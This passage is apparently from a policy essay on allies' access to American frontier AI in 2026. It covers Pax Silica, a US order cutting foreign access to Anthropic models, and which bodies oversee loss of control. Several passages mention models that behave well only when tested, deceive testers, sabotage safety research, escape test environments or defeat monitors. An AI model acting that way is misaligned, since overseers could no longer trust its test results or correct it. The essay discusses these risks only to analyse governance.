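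So an ally that has signed both documents has no vote on American AI policy and no right to use any American model. That isn't necessarily a fault in a supply-chain agreement, but an ally with doubts about an American training run would have no effective way to raise them through Pax Silica.

The United States has also had a dispute with an ally, the Philippines, over who would govern a Pax Silica project there. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for a planned industrial zone north of Manila, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied asking for immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors.

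### A rival club and a letter about loyalty

China now has its own AI coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization. Xi Jinping told the accompanying summit that no single country should monopolise AI. Nine more countries joined within about a month, bringing the total to 38, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

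China mainly offers models that people can download. These appeal to governments worried about losing access, because nobody can switch off downloaded weights from abroad. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, compared with 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. China has also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

That protection covers only the models already released. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A country that built its public services on Chinese models could keep the old ones but lose access to the next generation.

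According to the same report, the State Department had drafted a letter telling the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the draft reads. Membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan had prompted the concern by joining both groups, the only country then known to have done so.

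The State Department wouldn't comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents. The draft letter was undated, and The Next Web reported later in August that it hadn't been sent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published on 8 September, still described it as a draft that might or might not be sent.

Even though the draft has not been sent, it gives allies an idea of what membership might require. It never mentions China or WAICO by name, and Brookings points out that "duplicative initiatives" could also include a project that Japan, South Korea and Europe set up among themselves. The partnership of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues propose would be an obvious example. If Washington applied the rule that way, allies would have to stop building alternatives to stay in a group that guarantees them nothing.

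The threat may not be very strong, though. A country that left Pax Silica would lose some investment opportunities and goodwill, but no legal right to chips or models, since membership doesn't confer one. Washington would have to back the letter with export controls to make leaving seriously damaging, and it can already impose those on members and non-members alike.

### Three weeks without the strongest models

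In June 2026 the United States showed that it could order allies' access cut off without any letter about loyalty. Anthropic had just released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the company received an order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

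The order, as Anthropic described it, had no exception for allies, so it applied to a British intelligence analyst or a Japanese bank just as it did to a Chinese laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic employees who weren't American citizens. Some of them were presumably shut out of systems they had worked on, much as the British scientists were after the McMahon Act.

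Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. The company called the order a "misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

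The government's reasons are hard to judge. The order cited "national security authorities", but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. The government's most likely concern was cyberattacks. Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could fix them, but attackers could use the same ability to break in. Banning foreigners is a crude answer to that danger because it blocks not only attackers but also foreign banks and ministries that need to defend themselves. It does nothing about loss of control, because a misbehaving model is no safer when its user is American.

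At the G7 summit, which opened in Évian, France, three days later, allied leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme rather than retaliating or publicly demanding an end to the order. The scheme would let some foreigners use the most advanced American models to strengthen their cyberdefences. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the partners could be countries or companies. If the list covered only companies, a French bank might qualify while the French government had no claim of its own.

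Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the heads of AI companies at a lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration within two weeks of the order, although France had at first opposed joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty".

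When 34 countries agreed at a summit in Washington to pursue wider access to AI, their citizens were still barred from two of the best American models.

The government lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them, which one could find reassuring. Britain waited 12 years for Congress to amend the McMahon Act, but in 2026 American customers and a large American company were losing money from the first evening.

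But much of that pressure arose because the order hurt Americans, and it did so only because Anthropic's systems couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If AI companies now build systems to check nationality, which would be a sensible precaution after June, they could obey the next such order without inconveniencing Americans, and it might last much longer.

The episode also complicates the entente strategy's offer of shared benefits. O'Keefe preferred sharing access to sharing weights, so that a country that left the coalition would lose access. In June, members lost access even though they hadn't left or broken any rule. A government deciding whether to rely on American AI will reasonably want to know how it could prevent that, and there is currently no clear answer.

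### What the allies could do instead

No ally can match the United States on its own. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025. It expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, totals about €30 billion, and private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of that.

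Brookings therefore recommends what it calls "modular sovereignty". The allies would accept that they depend on America for some parts of AI and build their own strength in others. Together they could pay for large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country decided how to use the results. They would stay in Pax Silica and use it where it helps them, for example against Chinese pressure over minerals, but work outside it where they need something of their own.

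Allies could store spare chips, write software that can move between cloud providers, and keep open-weight models ready as a fallback, so that losing one supplier doesn't shut down a country's hospitals or power grid. Brookings would include Chinese open-weight models where an ally can adapt them securely. If a European hospital had done all this before June 2026, the order would have left it with a somewhat worse model for three weeks.

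Brookings thinks the allies' best opportunity is in AI for robots and industrial machinery, where American companies are less dominant. China is a strong competitor there and accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The allies couldn't beat it on price, but they could concentrate on systems that a government would never buy from China, such as the controls for railways, ports and water supplies, and agree to buy them from one another.

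Japan shows the promise and limits of this approach. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing AI models for factories, transport and health care, and Japanese manufacturers have decades of production data that nobody else can easily copy. But Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, whose supply the United States could restrict. Japan would therefore still need American hardware even if it relied less on American models.

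Money is another problem. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while Europe and its partners could now most plausibly raise tens of billions. It suggests joint European borrowing, which would face a long legal and political fight. South Korea has done well with less money. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, though its models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

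Allies could also use their hold over the supply chain as a threat, as Britain tried and failed to do with its uranium. The Netherlands could make deliveries of ASML's machines conditional on guaranteed access to American models. Brookings advises against this because it would provoke the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It lists several ways Washington could retaliate, including licence conditions on advanced chips and pressure through security ties. The United States also has some legal authority over foreign chip-making equipment that contains American technology, so it could interfere with the sales the Dutch would be threatening to stop.

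Carrying out the threat would hurt both sides because, as Giambertoni pointed out in a RAND study, ASML's sales pay for research that American AI hardware depends on. Both governments know this, so Washington may listen without being threatened.

None of these options would give the allies much power over American AI. Modular sovereignty would protect a country from being cut off, but it wouldn't let Japan or Germany delay an American training run or inspect the results. For that they would need votes in a joint project, a treaty, or models good enough to trade with the United States. Britain got the 1958 agreement in the last of these ways, 11 years after it decided to build a bomb.

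### The case for staying with Washington

An ally has good reasons to accept these terms for now. The United States has the best models, and its military protects most of these countries. According to the Reuters report, China has already used its near-monopoly of critical minerals against the United States in their tariff dispute, and Pax Silica is one of the few organised attempts to find other sources. An ally that turned to Chinese models to escape American pressure would give China influence over its affairs, and China would not be risking an alliance if it used that influence.

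The speed of AI progress is another reason. If Aschenbrenner or Amodei is even roughly right about how fast AI will advance, an independent European or Asian project would arrive too late to matter, and countries outside the American coalition would have the least influence at the most important time. Slower progress would strengthen the case for independence, because it would give the allies time to build something of their own and AI companies in other countries time to catch up.

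An ally can also stay close to Washington without trusting its intentions, because American companies need Dutch machines and Korean memory chips, and they want foreign customers. Those interests probably did more to restore access in July than any declaration. They would protect allies less if Washington decided to keep its strongest models for its own armed forces, because no customers would complain. Axios's reports of far more powerful internal models suggest that this is not a remote possibility.

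An ally could reasonably stay and ask for better terms, such as advance notice of any restriction, published reasons, and an exemption for named allies that a commerce secretary couldn't cancel by letter. Britain's experience suggests that the ally should get these terms written into an act of Congress while American companies still have no alternative to ASML's machines.

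## Who does the safety research, who pays and who sees the results?

An ally that got all these terms written into law could count on keeping its American models, but it still wouldn't know how they had behaved in testing. It would also need a right to see the results of safety research, which none of the three main plans clearly gives it.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed proposal for organising safety research in a government project. She takes no position on whether the United States should merge AGI development under government control, but asks how to make the merged project less dangerous if it happens. The table compares her answers with those of the main planners.

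| Design | Who does alignment research | Share of money or computing power | Who may read the results | What rivals get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's supply-chain coalition | Each AI company, while outside evaluators test its models | None set | Everyone can read the companies' risk reports; no rule for other findings | The published reports |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Researchers inside the merged project | Possibly a large fraction of computing power during the intelligence explosion | Not stated, beyond coordination with close allies | Not stated |
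| MacAskill's treaty | The company or companies that the project hires | None set | Not stated; the project owns its intellectual property | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's government project | Teams inside the project, one for each line of research | None set | The board, auditors, risk monitors and chosen US officials | Evidence of the danger if the US pauses; possibly joint work on verification |

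None of the four plans sets a fixed budget for alignment research. Aschenbrenner comes closest, but he would shift computing power to this research during the intelligence explosion, when the project's director would be most tempted to use it elsewhere. A minimum share agreed in advance would be harder to divert.

A safety quota would also need a careful definition of safety research, because some of that research makes AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This makes models both better behaved and more useful. A project could fill its quota with such work and leave harder questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its testers, unfunded.

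MacAskill's draft for Forethought requires two-thirds of the votes to transfer the project's intellectual property to a company, but not to publish a safety finding, so the United States could decide on its own whether to publish one.

Amodei's coalition would make the most information public, since Anthropic's framework requires companies to publish risk reports. But competing companies have commercial reasons to withhold the detailed findings behind their reports, and several might each pay to discover the same flaw.

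### How secrecy gets in the way

Suppose researchers on a government project discover that their newest model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Any developer training a similar model would want to know how the researchers found this out and what they think caused it.

A full explanation of a model's behaviour might describe the training data, the rewards the model received and the methods that brought out the behaviour, all of which a rival could use to build a better model. Testing methods can also help a rival. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find the upper limit of its abilities, but as Bucknall and colleagues point out, it also makes the model better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

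The project's security officers would therefore have good reason to classify the finding, and then only people with a clearance could work on it. This would shrink an already small pool of researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic AI risk. Vetting would probably exclude many foreigners who had heard of them. The American order of June 2026 shows how broadly a government may exclude foreigners, since it cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

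MacAskill thinks some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to work for a government project. He expects they would join more readily and accept stricter security if several countries ran it together.

Outsiders couldn't check the finding or any proposed fix. This is a bigger problem for AI safety than it was for the atomic bomb. The Trinity test of July 1945 settled whether the bomb worked, but no single test can do the same for a model's alignment, because a model that passes may have recognised the test. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a superficial fix can look effective while hiding a larger failure, and that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour. She also expects a project's incentives to favour staff who think the risks are low. Researchers with no stake in the schedule would be the obvious people to catch such mistakes, but classification would keep most of them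 out.

The Manhattan Project also had trouble with dissent. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Many of the project's other scientists disagreed with the four about bombing Japan and wrote unsuccessful appeals against it.

The United States has already set a classified threshold that determines which commercial models its government can preview. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the executive order that gives the government this "voluntary" preview before any other partner. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law, and it can appoint independent experts to test them.

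### Why a project would keep secrets anyway

The owner of a dangerous model can train it to refuse harmful requests, limit what it can reach and stop using it when tests go badly. These measures don't restrain a thief, who can train away the refusals and run the model anywhere. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that nobody can recall stolen weights.

Some safety findings are dangerous. A precise account of how to get around a model's safeguards helps its developer repair them, but attackers can use it too. According to RUSI, a disagreement about a flaw in a model's safeguards was part of the background to the June order.

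A single project could also order safety work that competing labs would skip. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, whereas a merged project would have no domestic competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats the security benefit of a merger as less certain. One project would have fewer systems to protect, though not necessarily fewer components, and it might provoke larger attacks earlier.

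Whoever can order safety work can also cancel it. If one of five competing labs drops its research on deception, the other four may carry on, but if a single project drops it, there may be nobody left with both the staff and a model advanced enough to study. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan partly guards against this by giving each line of alignment research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed.

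On balance, the case for guarding weights is much stronger than the case for hiding findings. Learning that a model cheated on its tests doesn't give a rival the model. Some findings do need protection, but a project could let vetted outsiders study the model on site and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, recommend that security concerns not impede evaluations critical for safety. Participants in a discussion summarised in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* wanted a shared framework for such access before any final decision on regulation, and raised the idea of a dedicated evaluation company or institute.

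### Safety research inside a secret project

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts strict security and tries to keep honest safety research going behind it. She announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three:

- It should keep assessing how hard alignment is.
- It should keep open the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI.
- It should plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI arrives.

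Assessing the difficulty of alignment is a research programme in its own right. If developers keep struggling to stop models from deceiving people or cheating in training, that suggests alignment is hard, while fixes that keep working as models get larger would suggest it is easier.

Her seven "safety features" cover more than safety research:

| Feature | What the project would do | What it mainly concerns |
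|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical staff report dangerous abilities, and protect those who dissent | Safety research |
| Pause protocols | Let staff stop a training run, and demand evidence of safety before it resumes | Acting on safety research |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to approve or refuse major steps | Acting on safety research |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Look for weaknesses in the alignment methods and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Safety research |
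| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for theft, threats of war and coups | Security |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries comply with limits on AI | Both |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and prepare safety work for them | Safety research |

Technical teams would report regularly, for example every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. They would also report after each set increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Any technical employee could stop a training run by going to one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the board would make the final decision.

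The audit team would do the most to improve the research. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling it on a group at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail. Another team would estimate the risk at each stage but have no say in what to do about it. She borrows this separation from a debate about hazardous chemicals, in which the US National Research Council warned in 1983 against blurring the line between estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The council didn't recommend separate staff, but she thinks the pressure to beat a rival justifies them.

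Her plan for automated research would be the hardest for a racing project to accept. She writes that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A project with a narrow lead would be under pressure to raise that limit just as reviewers were falling behind.

All this gives safety researchers many more ways to reach the leadership than Aschenbrenner's single chain of command does. But nearly everyone who read their findings would work for the project or the US government. The public might learn a little if the project took the form of a defence contract, because the Pentagon's inspector general could then investigate it, and the unclassified findings of that investigation would become public within 60 days of a report to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors have the technical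 knowledge, and suggests appointing a special one. She gives allied governments no seat on the board.

China might learn more than the allies in one situation. If the project paused because the board found a danger credible and saw no safe way forward for some time, she would have the United States tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence of what the model could do. That evidence might be one of the project's most closely guarded secrets, so somebody would have to prepare a shareable version before the crisis.

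Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to delay AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner and the congressional commissioners want a project in order to reach AGI first, so they would probably see the delay as a reason to loosen the rules.

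### What rivals could study together

Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology because both gained from it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing an alignment method could also benefit both sides, since an escaped Chinese model might harm Americans too. But many safety methods are part of how developers train a model, so they are harder to separate from that training than early permissive action links were from the weapons.

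Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint research: whether it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness. They then apply these questions to four proposed areas of cooperation.

Verification is a good subject for rival states to research together. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't improve the model, and governments can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a state that helped design a checking tool could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest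 developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them.

They also favour work on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting weights. This work reveals little because it writes down what everyone already knows. The problems are more likely to be political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests.

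Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. One partner could run safety experiments on a jointly owned computing cluster while the other used it to train a harmful model, unless someone monitored its use. Testing software is much safer to share. National safety institutes have already used Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot* in a joint trial.

In joint evaluations, coalition partners could safely compare how often models give false or biased answers. Testing cyberattack skills is riskier because it might require them to share sensitive knowledge about such attacks, and a good test would also help anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

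Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. Their list isn't meant to be complete, but none of the four areas is mainly about making a model do what people intend. Governments that kept to the safest kinds of cooperation could check on each other, but each would still have to solve alignment by itself.

Academics are less restricted. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

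The two easier areas have gained support since July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies asked for the ability to slow AI development. In a report on that request, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research.

Hastings-Woodhouse would make this cooperation easier by putting verification research outside the secret project, perhaps in a US Department of Energy laboratory. Staff would need less strict clearances, and foreign researchers could take part. Verification is hard because forbidden computations in a data centre can't be physically distinguished from permitted ones the way weapons-grade uranium can be distinguished from reactor fuel. One proposed solution is a device attached to AI chips that blocks forbidden computations.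 She cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work. American and Soviet scientists collaborated on a comparable problem in 1988, when they jointly tested seismic methods for checking a limit on nuclear tests.

### Public money and the companies' help

Allied governments also pay for a little alignment research outside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million in February 2026, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. According to the institute, grants can be up to £1 million, and the other contributors include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

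In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million for testing and research, as part of a larger AI package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for defence against biological threats, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for software vulnerabilities. These three come to £295 million, about two and a half times the institute's new funding. The institute spends some of its effort on misuse, for example by testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so alignment gets only part of the £120 million.

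The institute's extra £120 million is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the institute's extra money in about two hours and of the Alignment Project's £27 million in less than half an hour. Much of the $700 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, and the companies also fund safety research, so the comparison is a little unfair. But governments can't direct the companies' research or insist on seeing all of it, as they can with work they pay for.

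Even the public research depends on AI companies. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits may be a sensible way to get expensive tools, but a laboratory that relied on them for its main work could find it awkward to criticise the donors.

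American and British safety testing has moved towards national security. In April 2024 the two countries' safety institutes agreed to share research, information and staff, and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said they would work together "seamlessly". Since then, Britain's has been renamed the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mandate RUSI describes as reoriented around national security.

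Zelikow and colleagues, writing in 2024 for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, wanted governments to study both hostile uses of AI and loss of control over it. But an institute with a fixed number of experts has to choose between the two.

The 2024 agreement between the institutes didn't secure British access, either. As written, the June order applied even to the British institute's own testers.

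More money wouldn't solve the problem of access. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, but companies and governments haven't agreed on how much is enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A university team with a British grant can develop a test for deception on an open-weight model and publish the method. To try it on the strongest American models, the team would need their developers' permission and, after June 2026, might also need the US government's.

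## Which body is responsible for loss of control?

A researcher who finds that a new model deceives its testers needs a body to report to that has the power to act. American aviation has such a body in the Federal Aviation Administration. A mechanic who finds a dangerous crack in a wing can report it to the agency, which can ground every aircraft of that type and does not sell aircraft itself.

Five tests show how far a body has the same kind of responsibility for loss of control:

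- Mandate: an official text names loss of control as part of the body's job.
- Means: it has staff and money for this work.
- Authority: it can delay or stop a system even if the developer objects.
- Reports: developers have to tell it when something goes wrong.
- Independence: it doesn't answer to the people whose job is to win the race.

Independence is easy to overlook, but without it, a body that has all the powers it needs may still be reluctant to use them. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

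### How the plans do on the five tests

None of the alliance plans clearly passes all five:

| Plan | Mandate | Means | Authority | Reports | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition (national regulators) | Yes | Partly | Over releases | Yes | Partly |
| O'Keefe's agreement | Yes | Partly | Partly | Through inspections | Partly |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Partly | Partly | Yes | Internal only | No |
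| MacAskill's treaty | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's government project | Yes | Partly | Yes | Internal only | Partly |

Amodei's plan does fairly well because outside experts would test models for loss of control, one of four areas they would cover, and the government could block a release. But these powers belong to each country's own regulator, and the coalition would have no body responsible for loss of control. The power to block a release also doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, and the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are now internal.

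O'Keefe's international organisation could write a standard on loss of control and send inspectors to check whether a country enforces it. Only that country could stop a model, though the organisation could threaten to expel the country.

The Project would have the clearest authority, since one director could halt everything. But the same director would also have to reach superintelligence before China. Hastings-Woodhouse reduces this conflict by giving technical experts on the board legal power to refuse major steps, though they would still oversee a project that exists to build AGI.

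Of these plans, MacAskill's treaty does the worst job of assigning responsibility for loss of control. It defines a safe model but doesn't specify who checks whether a model meets the definition, and the members who vote on safety are also shareholders who profit from deployment. The members could improve the treaty fairly easily by adding an inspectorate with its own budget, a right to see every test result, and the power to delay a model until two-thirds of the founders vote to overrule it.

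The evaluators that Zelikow and colleagues propose would have the necessary mandate but not the necessary authority. MIRI's proposed agreement between the United States and China would solve the independence problem by using inspectors from the rival country. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have no interest in helping America win and would be glad to find a violation.

### Britain's institute

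Among existing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done some of the most visible work on loss of control. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security". Their announcement said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and the examples it gave were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

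AISI's work still includes loss of control. It describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and lists "alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on. It also has more than 100 technical staff, so it passes the tests of both mandate and means.

AISI lacks the authority to be responsible for loss of control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill didn't secure access in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British access returned only after 17 days. An evaluator in this position can't stop a release and may not see the model beforehand.

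AISI is only partly independent. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. But the British government isn't trying to build superintelligence first, so a warning from AISI doesn't threaten a national project. The companies may have more influence over AISI than ministers do, because it has to ask them for access to new models and so has a reason not to embarrass them.

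### The American bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. When the Commerce Department announced the change, it told CAISI to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to assess the state of international AI competition and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

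Loss of control isn't on that list, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add. Nobody has yet seen the worst cases, and a body that waits for a demonstration may get one too late. In its AI Action Plan a month later, the White House did ask CAISI to help the Pentagon's research agency with a programme on interpretability and control of AI systems. But this research role gives CAISI no say over whether a company may keep using a model that its owner can't control.

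The American government can cut off access to a model, as the commerce secretary did in June 2026 when he barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He used export controls, which govern who may have a technology, not whether its owner can control it. The executive order on frontier models provides for previews, but companies can refuse them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore has the authority to restrict a model, but for a purpose other than preventing loss of control.

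Two other bodies have remits closer to loss of control. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April of that year. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which must prepare a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. It must also study how far America's adversaries have got. The committee is due to report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and closes at the end of that year.

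This is one of the few official bodies anywhere whose mandate mentions AGI. But it writes policy for the armed forces' use of AI, so its remit wouldn't cover a company that lost control of a model in its own data centre. Its chairs also have to make sure the United States doesn't fall behind.

President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems, which gives it an advantage over CAISI and the Pentagon committee. Those reports go to a task force under the director of national intelligence, who answers to a president who says that whoever wins AI wins. A task force can also be dissolved as quickly as it was created. If the reports prove useful, Congress would need to assign a permanent body to receive them.

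*AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), a September commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of how the United States governs emerging risks. One such limit is that no single American body has all three of a mandate over private developers, the power to stop them and some distance from the race, although together the American bodies have most of what a responsible body needs.

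### The EU AI Office and the international network

The EU AI Office comes closest to passing all five tests. Its code of practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is law.

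The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to fine developers, require them to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. No American or British body has comparable powers for this purpose.

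These powers have gaps where the alliance plans would need them most. The Act doesn't cover AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably wouldn't cover much of what a government project built. Its main duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and the Commission can't easily stop an American company from using a model internally in California. The Commission could keep the model off the European market, but that wouldn't help much if no one could control the model any more.

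The office isn't wholly independent of the race either, because the Commission also promotes European AI and is planning large computing centres to reduce dependence on America. But Europe is so far behind that its regulators mostly deal with other countries' models, so they lose less than American officials would by delaying one. That could change if the "bridge powers" built their own frontier project.

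The institutes also have an international network. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By 2026, according to AISI's list of publications, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July to work on best practice in testing. It has no power over developers, and members don't have to tell it about incidents. It is useful because it lets testers in different countries, such as Japan and Britain, agree on how to measure the same behaviour.

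| Body | Mandate | Means | Authority | Reports | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary | Partly |
| CAISI | Not by name | Partly | No | Voluntary | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Pentagon steering committee | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | In the European market | Yes, if serious | Partly |
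| International network | No | No | No | No | Partly |

### Whether the new names changed the work

Three of these bodies dropped "safety" from their names between February 2025 and 2026. Critics took the British and American changes as signs that governments had stopped caring about loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said the British institute's work wouldn't change, but he also promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", which describes a human enemy.

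Judging by AISI's publications, Kyle was right about the work. The institute has published more than a dozen pieces on loss of control since the change. In April 2025 it released a set of tests for whether models can copy themselves, and that October it released a software library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI. During 2026 it studied whether models would sabotage safety research, whether agents could break out of their test environments, and whether people will find AI harder to oversee as it improves. It also tried to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. The institute published much less on these subjects under its old name, partly because it was smaller, with just over 30 researchers in May 2024.

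CAISI's work seems to have changed more. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, before release. In July 2026 they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and measured how far it was behind the American frontier at cyberattacks. A government needs such measurements to know its lead, but they provide little evidence about whether the leading models do what their owners intend.

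This is only one joint project, and CAISI does other work, but the difference fits the two mandates. The British announcement ruled out work on freedom of speech, and critics complained that it also dropped bias, but it didn't rule out work on loss of control. The American announcement gave CAISI a list of risks and a role in international competition. The mandate's wording probably matters more than the body's name. The staff matter too, since AISI hired people who wanted to study loss of control and they continued to do so.

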